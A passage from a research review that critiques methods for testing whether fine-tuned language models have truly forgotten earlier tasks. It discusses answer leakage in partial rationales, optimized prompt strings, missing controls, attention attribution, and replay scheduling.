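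In *RORA*, Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) demonstrated both weaknesses on a set of true-or-false questions. They compared human rationales with versions that had the answer added and versions that contained only the answer. LAS was undefined for both altered versions because every rationale leaked the answer, which left the non-leaking group empty. REV scored the answer alone at 0.147 and the human rationales at −0.038.

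Jiang and colleagues' own method starts by using a small model to predict the label from the rationale alone, and finds the words on which the prediction depends. Another model rewrites those words to suit each possible label. A final evaluator trains on all the versions, with a penalty for relying on the parts that differ between them. It gave scores of 0.115 for human reasoning, 0.119 for the same reasoning with the answer added, and 0.038 for the answer alone. When Jiang and colleagues removed these protections, the answer alone scored 0.673.

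Current work puts more weight on baselines. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026), language models predicting another model's output scored above 0.7 on several datasets when given only a task description and the class names. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports gains of 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points over a predictor that sees no explanation. High accuracy after reading an explanation therefore means little unless the accuracy without it is known. For the recovery curve, the score at k = 0 is not a sufficient baseline, because a forgotten model at k = 0 may not be guessing among the right labels.

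In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) avoid direct leakage by having an observer read a model's reasoning about one question on a passage, then predict the model's answer to a different question on the same passage. Reasoning from Llama-3-8B improved predictions of its own answers by 24.0 percentage points and predictions of other models' answers by an average of 18.2 points. So about three quarters of the benefit did not depend on which model wrote the reasoning, which mostly conveyed facts about the passage rather than about the model. A prefix written by Llama-3.1-70B might likewise help almost any model that can read it.

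*Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) offers a finer scale than GPT-4o's yes or no. It gives separate scores for how far the steps of a rationale explain an answer, state it as the conclusion, or reject the alternatives. Applied to prefixes, the third score would identify cases where the text rules out one label and leaves two.

The simplest remedy is to leave out prefixes that give away the answer. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave weak models partial reasoning from 12 stronger ones and ranked the stronger models by how much their reasoning helped. They then repeated the ranking using only prefixes in which the correct answer had not yet appeared. The two rankings agreed fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.84, so leaked answers did not decide the order, though accuracy itself may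 have fallen. Sun and colleagues could similarly judge whether each of the 500 test prefixes for each task gives away the answer, then plot a second recovery curve for those that do not.

### Prefixes that would isolate each kind of information

Filtering removes the answer and leaves the other kinds of information in place. To separate those, an experimenter has to change the prefix and see what happens to accuracy:

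| Prefix | Shows the task? | Evidence about this question |
|---|---|---|
| Generic opening, such as "Let me think about this carefully" | no | none |
| Opening that names the task | yes | none |
| Rationale from another question in the same task | yes | none |
| Correct rationale | yes | for the right label |
| Rationale for a wrong label | yes | for a wrong label |

The opening that names the task is probably the most useful of these. It would raise a model without the ability to only about one-third accuracy on MNLI. If the model still has the ability but the instruction fails to trigger it, the same opening might restore accuracy to 80%. Leaked evidence could not explain that result, because the opening would be identical for every question.

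A rationale from another question also shows the style of reasoning and, if it is long enough, the labels, but it can lower accuracy. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, inserted unhelpful text at the start of models' reasoning about mathematics, science and programming. Some of it was generic rambling, some addressed an unrelated question, and some led to a wrong answer. The models had forgotten nothing and solved more than 70% of the problems without the inserted text. Accuracy fell with every kind of text, by up to 92% of its original value.

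Even the first tenth of the reasoning about an unrelated question seriously hurt performance, and the largest model was affected more than the smallest. Yang and colleagues read 30 of the largest model's failures with these short prefixes and found that in 28 of them the model had continued in the style of the unrelated text. Yet when asked directly, large models identified such text as irrelevant almost perfectly.

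A poor score with a mismatched prefix therefore does not show that the model lacks the ability. The gap between the scores with a correct and a mismatched prefix also does not measure the information in the correct one. If a model scored 80% with the correct prefix and 40% with the mismatched one, some of the 40-point gap would come from the mismatched prefix hurting performance. A generic opening is a better reference point, though its wording matters too. One of the generic texts that Yang and colleagues wrote ends by announcing that the answer follows, which could make a model stop reasoning too soon. An opening that breaks off mid-thought would be safer.

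Researchers can test how far a model follows the prefix by giving it part of a rationale for a wrong label. The prompt Sun and colleagues used could produce such rationales if given wrong labels. A model that still answers correctly after reading the first 40% of one must be getting the answer from somewhere other than the prefix. If the model gives the wrong label, the result is harder to interpret, because capable models also followed bad reasoning in experiments by Yang and colleagues and by Pal and colleagues. Researchers can then compare the model with its earlier version, from before it forgot the task. If the earlier version resisted wrong rationales and the current one follows them, the model has come to depend more on the prefix, and its recovery with correct rationales is weaker evidence that it still knows the task. Sun and colleagues had both versions of their models but ran none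 of these controls.

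## Can the ability return when none of the reasoning is supplied?

The leakage problem would go away if experimenters could get a model that seems to have forgotten a task to write the whole rationale itself. Sun and colleagues try this in their second experiment by adding only meaningless text to the instruction. The models correctly answered more than 90% of the questions they had stopped getting right. The claim that the abilities survive rests mainly on this result. However, the researchers used the correct answers to find the meaningless text, so the text itself may have carried information about the answers.

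### One string for each question

For each task, the experiment used 100 questions that a model had answered correctly before the later training and wrongly after it. For each question, an automatic search looked for a string of tokens to add to the instruction, changing the string step by step to make a chosen target text more probable as the opening of the model's reply. The prompt did not contain the target text. In the final test, the model received the question and the finished string, and had to write the rationale and the answer on its own.

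Sun and colleagues used three targets:

| Target | Content |
|---|---|
| Answer-based | a statement of the correct answer, then the opening of the reference rationale |
| Reference rationale | its first 20% |
| The model's own rationale from before it forgot | its first 20% |

They stopped at 20% because their leakage check had found that few openings of that length give the answer away. The recovery rate is the share of lost answers that come back:

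recovery rate = (sampled questions answered correctly with their strings) ÷ (all sampled questions)

Mistral-7B reached 100% on MNLI and 95.44% on QQP (Quora Question Pairs), which tests whether a model can tell if two questions mean the same thing. The QQP figure is presumably an average over several runs, since a single run on exactly 100 questions would give a whole-number percentage.

### Recovering an answer without the ability

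Accuracy on these samples starts at zero because the researchers kept only questions that the model now got wrong. In QQP, the model decides whether or not two questions mean the same thing, so any string that flips a wrong answer counts as a recovery. MNLI has three labels, so a random switch from a wrong label to another is right half the time. A meaningless string can easily change a model's answer, so some recovery would occur even if the skill were gone. Testing random strings of the same length, chosen without a search, would show how much recovery to expect by chance.

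Repeated attempts could add to this. If the search tries many strings and stops at the first one that yields the right answer, a model that guesses evenly among three labels would succeed within six attempts on about 91% of questions (1 − (2/3)⁶ ≈ 0.91). The problem doesn't arise if the search stops on another criterion, such as the probability of the target.

A more basic worry is that the search fits each string to a single question using the correct answer. With the answer-based target, the search favours strings that make the model open by stating the correct label. A model that has already written "entailment" doesn't need to compare the sentences, so recovery with this target is no evidence that the ability survived. The other targets usually leave the label out, but an opening can still hint at it, so a string that makes the opening more likely may also make the label more likely.

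Keeping the strings short would not prevent this. *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) proposes a length limit for a similar problem. It counts a text as memorised only if a prompt shorter than the text makes the model produce it exactly. This rule makes sense for sentences, but labels are too short for it. Even a single token from a vocabulary of 30,000 can carry almost 15 bits of information, and picking one of three labels takes only about 1.6.

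The published strings consist mostly of exclamation marks and fragments of words. One, for a yes-or-no question about a passage, includes "doesn", "mentioned" and "However", which would fit a rationale for "no". The example comes without its question, so this is only a hint that the strings have some meaning.

The strings also restored more accuracy than the recovery curve suggests they should. Mistral-7B needed 60% of the rationale to recover steadily on MNLI, but it recovered every sampled MNLI question with strings meant to elicit at most the first 20%. If a string only made the model write that opening, it should work about as well as supplying the opening directly. But the 7B models had regained only part of their lost accuracy at k = 0.2, so the strings must have some other effect as well. A string stays in the context while the model writes the rest of its rationale, so it could keep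 the model on the task throughout or keep pushing it towards the label.

Sun and colleagues compared the rationales with what the same models had written before forgetting, using ROUGE-L, a score from 0 to 1 based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. On MNLI, the rationales written with the strings scored 0.287, compared with 0.276 for the failed rationales written without them and 0.439 for models that had kept practising old tasks. So the strings restored the correct answers but hardly any of the old wording. Different words can express the same reasoning, but if the strings had simply brought back the old skill, more of the old wording would probably have returned too.

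### What searches can do with other models

Research on fitted prompts suggests that the search might work almost as well for wrong answers as for right ones. Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, took passages from Wikipedia and searched for prompts of up to ten tokens that would make a chosen token the most probable continuation. They succeeded more than 97% of the time when the chosen token was the true one, and at least 85% of the time when it was among the 75 tokens that the model had ranked as most likely. When they drew target tokens from the model's whole ranking, they still succeeded 46% of the time with Falcon-7b. The MNLI labels appear in the instruction as options, so all three are probably among the likelier tokens. But forcing a single token is easier than steering a whole rationale, so these rates may not hold for rationales.

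A search can also elicit text that a model cannot have learned. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) found a 22-token string that made Llama 2 13B, which is also in the forgetting experiment, likely to produce a 23-token remark by the basketball player Jalen Brunson. He made the remark in 2026, long after the model was trained. The string contained several words from the remark. The same kind of search worked for a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky. The model may well have memorised that line, but the search's success can't establish that it did.

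The search becomes even more powerful when it can use any numbers as input instead of real tokens. In *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025) needed an average of 3.07 of these fitted inputs to make a Llama2 model produce text it had never seen about invented authors, and 2.95 for a copy trained on that text. They note that searches over real tokens, like the one in the suffix experiment, are weaker and may therefore suit audits better.

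Research on factual knowledge had already met this problem. Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, fitted one prompt for each kind of fact, such as a person's birthplace, and tested it on different facts of that kind. They repeated the procedure on a network with random weights, which contains no factual knowledge. Prompts made of fitted numbers still produced some correct answers, mostly by eliciting the most common answer for each kind of fact. Prompts found by searching over real words produced none, although Zhong and colleagues caution that a random network is hard to fit and may understate what a prompt can pick up. *Give Me the Facts!* (2023), a survey of this research, leaves open whether fitted prompts get better results because of knowledge that the prompts themselves add. It is harder for Sun and colleagues to rule this out, because they fit each string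 to the same question they test it on.

### Two missing controls

Sun and colleagues report no search with wrong targets and no search on a model that had never learned the task.

A wrong-target control would aim the search at the opening of a rationale for an incorrect label. MNLI suits this control because it has three labels. Suppose the right answer is "entailment" but the model, having forgotten, now answers "neutral". One search could aim at "entailment" and another at "contradiction", so both would have to change the model's current answer. If both succeed about 95% of the time, the strings decide the answer and the recovery rate is not evidence of ability. If "entailment" is much easier to reach, the model must still be able to tell, at least to some extent, which label fits the sentences. QQP has only two labels, so the researchers would have to take questions that the model still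 answers correctly and test how easily strings make it fail.

A never-trained control would apply the search to a copy of the model that was not trained on MNLI. If the recovery rate for that copy were near 100%, the experiment could not show that anything learned from MNLI survived. A much lower rate would strongly support Sun and colleagues. This kind of control can change conclusions considerably even in simpler settings. Cooper and colleagues gave the model OLMo 2 32B the beginnings of Wikipedia passages and counted how often it reproduced the next ten tokens exactly. It did so about 24% as often for passages outside its training data as for passages in it, so roughly a quarter of the apparent memorisation was due to the text being predictable.

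### One set of examples for the whole task

Both controls would matter less if the same added text worked for every question, because that text could not contain each question's answer. An earlier version of the experiment came close to this. In *Reviving Dormant Memories*, Sun and Gao (2024) put worked examples from unrelated tasks before the instruction, a method called task-agnostic prefix prompting. In one example, the task is to decide whether an agent or a customer wrote a message confirming a flight booking. Each example has a question, a rationale and an answer under fixed headings. The model that has forgotten a task then receives a question from that task and responds under the same headings.

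This recovered only part of the lost accuracy. Llama2-13B regained more than Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B did. Sun and Gao suspect that the best possible examples would restore accuracy completely, but they did not find them.

The partial recovery is still better evidence than the near-total recovery with fitted strings, because choosing examples reveals little about the test answers. Sun and Gao tried different sets and numbers of examples and kept the best combination for each task. If they tried 100 combinations, choosing the best would convey less than 7 bits about the test questions, whereas specifying the labels of 100 MNLI questions takes about 158 bits. The choice can still inflate the result. If they chose using the test questions, the best of 100 combinations could look about five points better than it is through luck alone.

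The examples also prompt the model to answer with one of the options in the instruction, which is enough for guessing. Any recovery beyond guessing has to come from the model, though possibly from a general skill it acquired in pretraining. In the published version, Sun and colleagues replaced the examples with fitted strings. The new method recovers far more, but it loses the main advantage of the old one, that the added text couldn't contain the answers.

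### Weaker reliance on the instruction

Sun and colleagues also propose a cause for pseudo-forgetting. They argue that after later training, the model depends less on the instruction while it writes its rationale, so the instruction no longer steers it to the right ability. Sun and Gao credit a similar idea to Kotha and colleagues (2024), who suggest that a model first infers which task it faces and that fine-tuning biases this inference towards recent tasks.

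To measure the dependence, the researchers look at the attention layers, the parts of the network in which the processing of one token draws on other tokens. An attention weight sets how strongly one token draws on another. The question is how much the weights linking the instruction to the rationale affect the model's loss, a number that is high when the model finds a text improbable. For a weight A and a loss F, the attribution is:

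Attr(A) = A × ∫₀¹ [∂F(αA) ÷ ∂A] dα

The formula scales the weight up from zero to its actual value and adds up how sensitive the loss is to it along the way. For a single weight, the result equals the total change in the loss. If the loss is 2.0 when the weight is zero and 1.4 at its actual value, the attribution is −0.6. The researchers approximate the integral with 20 steps. They then drop the minus signs, add the values for all links between instruction tokens and rationale tokens, and divide by the number of sentences in the rationale.

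They compared models before and after forgetting, and correct with incorrect rationales from the same model after forgetting. In both comparisons, failure was associated with weaker dependence on the instruction. The pattern also appeared on RTE, where they measured Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B.

This fits real loss of the ability as well as it fits the proposed cause. In their data, the "instruction" includes the question, so for MNLI it contains both sentences that the model has to compare. A model that could no longer compare sentences would presumably use them less too. When a model that has forgotten the task assigns the northerner's cloak and hat to probability theory, its low dependence on the instruction is mostly further evidence that it ignored the passage. Rationale length could also affect the result, since a rationale with short sentences has fewer links to add up per sentence. To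 show that weak reliance causes the failure, one would have to strengthen only those links inside the model and see whether the right answers return.

### Measuring how well an instruction guides the model

The same account led Sun and colleagues to a score for how well an instruction guides a model towards a correct rationale. It uses perplexity, which measures how improbable a model finds a text. For a rationale r of n tokens:

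PPL(r) = [p(r₁) × p(r₂ | r₁) × … × p(rₙ | r₁, …, rₙ₋₁)]^(−1/n)

A perplexity of 1 means that the model was certain of every token. A perplexity of 10 means that, on average, it was as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among ten tokens. The Rationale-Guidance Difficulty score compares the perplexity of a rationale r after the instruction x with its perplexity when the instruction is missing:

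RGD = PPL(r | x) ÷ PPL(r)

A low score means that the instruction makes the rationale much more probable. For example, with the instruction, a model might give the four tokens of a made-up rationale probabilities of 0.8, 0.5, 0.625 and 0.25. Their product is 0.0625, so the perplexity is 2. Without the instruction, the probabilities are 0.02, 0.05, 0.4 and 0.25, so the perplexity is 10 and the score is 2/10 = 0.2. If the perplexity with the instruction rises to 5 after later training and the perplexity without it stays at 10, the score rises to 0.5, which means the instruction now raises the rationale's probability by less.

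The ratio can also stay the same when the model assigns the rationale a much lower probability than before. If later training raised the perplexity from 2 to 5 with the instruction and from 10 to 25 without it, the ratio would still be 0.2.

Sun and Gao give one comparison from actual models. For Mistral-7B on QQP, the average score rose from 0.0040 before forgetting to 0.0046 afterward, while accuracy fell from 78.4% to 60.0%. The standard deviation nearly tripled, from 0.0014 to 0.0039, which is several times the rise in the average. A minority of questions with very high scores may therefore account for most of the change.

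The derivation of the score assumes that each instruction activates only its own abilities. Taken literally, this rules out the errors that the score is supposed to explain, such as a sentence-inference instruction activating topic classification. It would be enough to assume that any other active abilities add almost nothing to the probability of a correct rationale. Even this is doubtful for MNLI and RTE, because both require the ability to compare two texts.

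A simplified model, which is not the researchers' own derivation, shows a further difficulty. If a is the matching ability and no other ability contributes, then:

p(r | x) = p(a | x) × p(r | a, x)

The first factor is the probability that the instruction activates the ability, and the second is the probability that the active ability produces the rationale. Suppose they start at 0.8 and 0.5, which gives the rationale a probability of 0.4. That probability falls to 0.2 whether the instruction becomes half as effective (0.4 × 0.5) or the ability becomes half as good (0.8 × 0.25). The score depends on the product, so it cannot distinguish pseudo-forgetting from real loss unless we already know that the ability is intact.

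### Replay guided by the score

The score also has a practical use. In replay, a model that is learning a new task also practises some examples of earlier ones. Sun and colleagues measure the score for every earlier task and give each task a share of the replay examples in proportion to it:

examples for task j = (score of task j ÷ sum of the scores of all earlier tasks) × total number of replay examples

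With 200 examples to share out and scores of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 for three earlier tasks, the tasks would get 40, 60 and 100 examples. The main rival method, InsCL, compares the tasks' instructions and gives more replay to tasks that differ more from the new one. These are the average accuracies over all fifteen tasks at the end of training, in percent:

| Version and model | No replay | Equal replay | Replay by score | InsCL |
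|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, Qwen2-0.5B | 51.75 | 71.78 | 74.69 | 74.06 |
| 2024, Llama2-7B | 66.50 | 78.59 | 81.07 | 80.56 |
| 2024, Mistral-7B | 69.09 | 76.01 | 76.42 | 76.25 |
| 2024, Llama2-13B | 70.27 | 80.81 | 81.05 | 81.86 |
| 2025, Mistral-7B | 51.48 | 72.15 | 74.91 | 76.17 |

Mistral-7B forgot far more in the 2025 version than in the 2024 one, perhaps partly because a different model, Qwen2.5-72B, wrote the rationales for the 2024 version. In both versions, most of the benefit comes from having any replay at all. Mistral-7B gained 23.43 points in 2025 from replay guided by the score, and equal replay accounts for 20.67 of them. InsCL, which compares the tasks and doesn't measure how hard the rationales are, did 1.26 points better than replay guided by the score. The score is a reasonable guide to which tasks need practice, but it has no clear advantage over comparing the tasks.

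The success of replay doesn't support the view that accuracy falls because the instruction guides the model poorly rather than because knowledge is lost, although Sun and Gao read it that way. A model trained with replay keeps practising the old tasks while it learns the new ones, so it never reaches the state in which its accuracy has fallen. Without replay, later training might only hide the skill of comparing sentences in one model but erase it in another. With enough replay, both models would keep comparing sentences throughout and score well at the end, so their scores wouldn't distinguish the two cases. The replay examples also include correct rationales and answers, so they can teach a skill again as well as preserve it.

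*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* points out that accuracy at one point in training doesn't show whether knowledge is erased or hidden, so the low accuracy without replay is also inconclusive. A more direct test is to let the model forget the task, retrain it briefly, and compare its progress with that of a model learning the task for the first time.

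## Does recovery separate models that have the ability from models that lack it?

The partial-rationale test can mislead in two directions. In a false positive, a model without the ability reaches the right answers because the prefix helps it enough. In a false negative, a model with the ability fails to make use of the prefix. How much a recovery proves depends on how often models of each kind recover:

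odds of ability after a recovery = odds before × (recovery rate with the ability ÷ recovery rate without it)

Suppose a model is equally likely to have the ability or lack it, and 95% of models with the ability recover. If 80% of models without the ability also recover, then seeing the model recover raises the probability that it has the ability from 50% to 54%. If 10% of models without the ability recover, the probability rises to 90%.

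Sun and colleagues give neither rate for their models that had forgotten skills. Experiments on models that forgot nothing can help estimate these rates, because a rise in accuracy in those models cannot come from recovering a skill that later training had hidden.

### Accuracy also rises in models that forgot nothing

In their forecasting work, van Adrichem and colleagues raised the hint level H, the share of the reference solution that a model saw, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. In truncation, H is the prefix fraction k. In masking, a mask marker replaces a randomly chosen share (1 − H) of the solution's words. At H = 0.3, truncation shows the first 30% of the words, and masking shows 30% scattered from beginning to end.

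The researchers had strong models write ten correct solutions to each of 60 AIME problems and 176 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. To keep the answers out of the hints, they then had a model rewrite every solution to stop before the final step and never state the answer. A search still found the answer string in 19 of the 600 AIME solutions and 158 of the 1,760 exam solutions, but only four of the AIME solutions and two of the exam solutions stated the answer. In the rest, the string appeared incidentally, for example as part of a larger number. This control on leaked answers is much stricter than any in the forgetting experiment, although a solution that stops one step short leaves the tested model little to do.

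Accuracy rose smoothly with H in every model, including those near zero without a hint. Models in the Delphi family were pretrained with between 3 × 10¹⁸ and 10²³ arithmetic operations (FLOPs). On school mathematics, the Delphi models below 10²² FLOPs solved between 0.5% and 2% of the problems unaided. When they saw a random half of the solution's words, all of them from 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs upward scored above 7%. Some of that gain may be leakage, because on this test the researchers removed only the final answer line from the masked solutions, whereas in the truncated ones they also blanked out the answer wherever else it appeared.

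A single formula describes accuracy for all the models in a family at all hint levels:

accuracy(C, H) = max(F, L + (U − L) × σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃)), with σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z))

C is the scale of the model, measured as the base-10 logarithm of its training compute or parameter count. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1 along an S-shaped curve, with σ(0) = 0.5. L and U are the lower and upper ends of the curve, and F is a floor below which the predicted accuracy cannot fall. β₁ and β₂ weight scale and help, and β₃ shifts the curve. With these six numbers fitted to each family, the formula was off by about three percentage points on average for truncation and masking.

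The formula adds the effects of scale and help, so more of one can make up for less of the other. With made-up values of β₁ = 2 and β₂ = 4, giving the model half the solution (4 × 0.5 = 2) raises accuracy as much as ten times more training compute (2 × 1 = 2). A high score with help could therefore reflect a capable model or a large amount of help. But the experimenter knows the amount of help, H, so anyone who has fitted the curve for a model family can subtract the effect of the help and estimate how capable the model is. The forgetting experiment has no such reference curve.

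Some kinds of help raise accuracy without revealing anything about the model. As a control, van Adrichem and colleagues calculated the score of a model that receives the correct answer with probability H and otherwise works unaided:

accuracy with help = H + (1 − H) × accuracy without help

At H = 0.4, every model that solves nothing unaided scores 40%, whether it is close to solving the problems or nowhere near. The researchers prove that help of this kind can't improve a forecast, because the helped score depends only on the unaided one. If a recovery curve rose only because some prefixes gave the answer away, it couldn't improve a forecast either.

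Partial solutions make it possible to rank weak models with fewer attempts. One study chose seven models whose unaided accuracy on AIME was between 0.06% and 0.81%. One attempt per problem with truncated solutions of various lengths ranked the models about as well as five attempts without help. What a model does with part of a solution therefore depends on its ability, as the partial-rationale test assumes.

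But truncation at a single hint level typically scored only 0.48 on a scale where 1 is the true order and 0 is chance. On AIME, agreement with the true order peaked at H = 0.7 and dropped sharply when the models saw the complete solution. At that point, the score presumably measures how well a model can read a solution rather than how close it is to finding one. Masking on AIME ranked the models no better than one unaided attempt, because some families gained more than others from the same hint. Comparing recovery points across Llama2, Mistral and Qwen2 models is therefore risky, since a shorter prefix doesn't necessarily mean that more of the ability survived.

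### Sudden recoveries behind a smooth curve

A recovery curve averages over hundreds of questions, so it can look quite different from the curve for any one of them. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Staying in the Sweet Spot*, measured separate curves for 100 mathematics problems. They gave a 3-billion-parameter model different shares of a worked solution and sampled 100 attempts for each share. On most problems, accuracy stayed near zero until a critical part of the solution appeared, then climbed quickly to almost 100%.

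To describe these curves, they borrowed the three-parameter logistic model from research on exams. It predicts whether a person will answer an exam question correctly from the person's ability and three properties of the question: its difficulty, how sharply it separates strong from weak candidates, and the chance of guessing right. Li and colleagues assume that a hint lowers the difficulty in proportion to its length. If k is the share of the solution supplied, their formula amounts to:

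accuracy(k) = b + (1 − b) ÷ (1 + e^(−s(k − m)))

Here b is the chance of guessing right, s is the steepness, and m is the midpoint, where accuracy has climbed halfway from b to 1. A more capable model has a lower m, because it needs less of the solution. With made-up values of s = 20 and m = 0.5, the formula gives these accuracies:

| k | No chance of guessing (b = 0) | Three equally likely labels (b = 1/3) |
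|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 33% |
| 0.2 | 0% | 33% |
| 0.4 | 12% | 41% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 67% |
| 0.6 | 88% | 92% |
| 0.8 | 100% | 100% |

In a separate check with a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, a logistic curve explained 93% of the variation in accuracy, compared with 69% for a straight line. The top of these curves means little, because a complete solution includes the answer. The sharp rise before that point is more interesting, and it occurred without any forgetting.

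Average accuracy can recover gradually even when the model's answers to each question go from mostly wrong to mostly right within a narrow range of k. For example, if a third of the questions have their midpoint at 0.3, a third at 0.5 and a third at 0.7, with s = 20 and b = 0, average accuracy is 4% at k = 0.2, 33% at 0.4, 67% at 0.6 and 96% at 0.8.

Sun and colleagues could learn more from how much of the prefix the model needs to answer each question correctly than from the average. If the model needs the decisive comparison between the two sentences, the prefix probably supplied the reasoning, but if it needs only an opening that restates the task, it probably did the reasoning itself.

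The total rise can be large even without forgetting. Agrawal, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Off-Context GRPO*, supplied solution prefixes for hard competition problems, and the success rate went from 9.1% with no prefix to 79.0% with a full one. They use such prefixes in training, where the aim is a model that succeeds unaided, so they don't give a helped success full credit. Its average weight is:

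weight = success rate without help ÷ success rate with help

For the two rates above, the weight is 0.091 ÷ 0.790, or about 0.12. Discounting recoveries in the same way would not separate hidden abilities from lost ones. A forgotten model almost never succeeds without help, so the weight would be close to zero whether the ability was hidden or lost.

### Models that cannot use the help

The weaker Delphi models, those below 10²² FLOPs, scored at most 12% even when given the whole solution except its answer. This is probably not a false negative, since the same models solved no more than 2% of the problems unaided and may have lacked the ability. But a model needs some skill to follow a solution and draw the conclusion, and one that lacked this skill would fail the partial-rationale test whatever else it knew.

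van Adrichem and colleagues got further with these weak models by mixing in a stronger one. At each token, they took the scores that the stronger model gave to the possible next tokens, multiplied them by H, and added them to the tested model's own scores. With enough weight on the stronger model, every Delphi model approached the same high accuracy. At moderate to high values of H, accuracy would have improved further if they had ignored the tested model's scores altogether. So a weak model can fail with one kind of help and score well with another, and neither result says much about what it could do alone.

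Li and Goyal (2025), in *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, ran an experiment much closer to the partial-rationale test, because they placed the supplied reasoning at the start of the model's own. They studied 15 open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Among other things, they measured guidability, which is how well a model can build on correct reasoning from a stronger model. For each model, they chose problems that it solved at most once in eight attempts. They gave it the first 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the reasoning of one of three stronger models and let it continue. They tested ten models on mathematics, leaving out the five best because those had too few unsolved problems. They tested seven models on code.

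On the mathematics problems that all ten models found too hard, no model averaged more than 9.2% across the four lengths. This figure is a success rate and not a gain, and some of the problems may have been ones that a model solved once in eight attempts to begin with. When each model faced all the problems that were too hard for it in particular, including ones that other models could solve, the averages ranged from 19.7% to 35.0%. The highest belonged to R1-Llama-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model that had learned from the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, one of the three stronger models:

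| Share of the reasoning supplied | Solved, problems too hard for all ten models | Solved, problems too hard for this model | Supplied reasoning already contained the answer (problems too hard for this model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5.2% | 20.8% | 5.4% |
| 40% | 5.8% | 29.6% | 15.7% |
| 60% | 10.4% | 40.0% | 27.6% |
| 80% | 13.3% | 49.7% | 34.8% |

Across the ten models, 18.6% of the supplied prefixes contained the correct answer, and the models solved 26.7% of the problems. These leaked answers could therefore explain most of the successes, but the models did not always use a correct answer in the prefix. At the longest prefix length, 46.2% of the prefixes given to the smallest DeepSeek-trained model contained the answer, but it solved only 43.0% of the problems. Li and Goyal found that models often rejected correct reasoning and continued with incorrect reasoning.

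Results on code looked much better, reaching 47.3% on the shared problems. To measure how much of this came from the prefix, the researchers ran a closed condition, in which the model had to answer at once. At the 80% prefix length, three of the seven models did at least as well answering at once as they did continuing the reasoning. Two 1.5-billion-parameter models gained almost nothing from continuing at any prefix length.

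Li and Goyal's figures show exceptions to their conclusion that models cannot genuinely continue such reasoning. OpenThinker3-1.5B solved 29.4% of its code problems when it continued from the first fifth of the reasoning, and 10.4% when it had to answer immediately. Most of its successes with short prefixes required further reasoning by the model, which may have included starting over.

### How often a prefix creates success

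The low mathematics scores support the partial-rationale test, because if correct reasoning rarely lets a model solve problems that were beyond it, a recovery is harder to attribute to the prefix. Li and Goyal also gave the models prefixes for problems that they solved in all eight unaided attempts, so we can compare success rates with and without the ability. R1-Llama-8B solved 98.4% of these easy problems after a prefix from a stronger model. That is about 11 times its 8.7% average on the problems too hard for all ten models, so a success with a prefix would be strong evidence of ability. But it is only 2.8 times the 35.0% it scored on the problems too hard for it in particular.

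But none of the models in this comparison had an ability that they couldn't use unaided. A model that solves a problem eight times out of eight hardly needs a prefix, and a model that has a hidden ability after forgetting might do much worse than 98.4%. The ratio also depends heavily on the task. A few sentences of correct reasoning can supply most of what a model needs to answer an MNLI question, so prefixes probably help models without the ability succeed more often there than on competition problems.

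The differences between the mathematics experiments support the same conclusion. Full solutions raised success to 79.0% in the experiment by Agrawal and colleagues, and to nearly 100% on single problems in the one by Li and colleagues. Their solutions were concise, with at most five steps. Li and Goyal provided at most the first 80% of long reasoning traces, in which a given percentage of the text may contain much less of the solution. A rationale for MNLI is more like the concise solutions.

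### Continuing someone else's reasoning

Using another author's reasoning is a different ability from solving the question alone. The model has to follow the argument, accept steps it did not work out, and see where they lead. When a model writes its own reasoning, it tends to choose steps it can continue from. A prefix by a stronger author can take the model to a point it would never have reached alone, where the author could take the next step but the model cannot. If a forgotten model stops there, we learn little about whether it could have solved the question in its own way.

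However, a change of author alone does not seem to make models fail. On problems they solved every time unaided, all 15 models scored between 98.1% and 99.7% after a prefix from a stronger model. Li and Goyal take this as evidence that low scores on harder problems come from limited ability rather than unfamiliar text. But a model could also solve these easy problems by ignoring the prefix and starting again, so the result doesn't prove that it can build on another model's reasoning.

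Like Yang and colleagues, Li and Goyal tested unhelpful prefixes. In a second measure, recoverability, they interrupted a model's reasoning on a problem it could solve and inserted the opening of its own reasoning about a different problem. On mathematics problems that all 15 models solved every time unaided, average accuracy fell to 74.9%. AM-Thinking-32B, the best of the 15 at mathematics, scored only 33.4%, while the much weaker Qwen3-1.7B scored 98.4%. When the researchers took the inserted text from other models instead, the scores of 14 of the 15 models changed by less than five points.

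The unrelated text did the most damage when it came at the beginning. One 32-billion-parameter model solved only 21.0% of the problems in that case, but 74.5% when the first paragraph of its own reasoning came before the unrelated text. Li and Goyal suggest that such paragraphs matter because they usually restate the question. The example prefix that Sun and colleagues published also starts by restating the question, which should help a model that has the ability stay on the task.

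Using a prefix that the model wrote itself avoids the problem of giving it another author's reasoning. Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, had five models solve mathematics and science problems, kept the first 75% of each model's reasoning, and had the model write the rest again. They call the tendency to return to the same answer prefix consistency. In all 20 combinations of model and test, the models returned to correct answers more often than to wrong ones. On problems that a model sometimes solved and sometimes failed, the rates ranged from 45.0% to 95.5% for correct answers and from 14.0% to 61.7% for wrong ones.

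The lower end of the range for correct answers suggests that the test can produce false negatives. In one combination, a model given three quarters of its own correct solution failed to reach the same answer more than half the time. Some of the original successes may have been lucky, and these problems were at the edge of the models' ability. Even so, one failed continuation is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability, and experimenters should sample several for each question.

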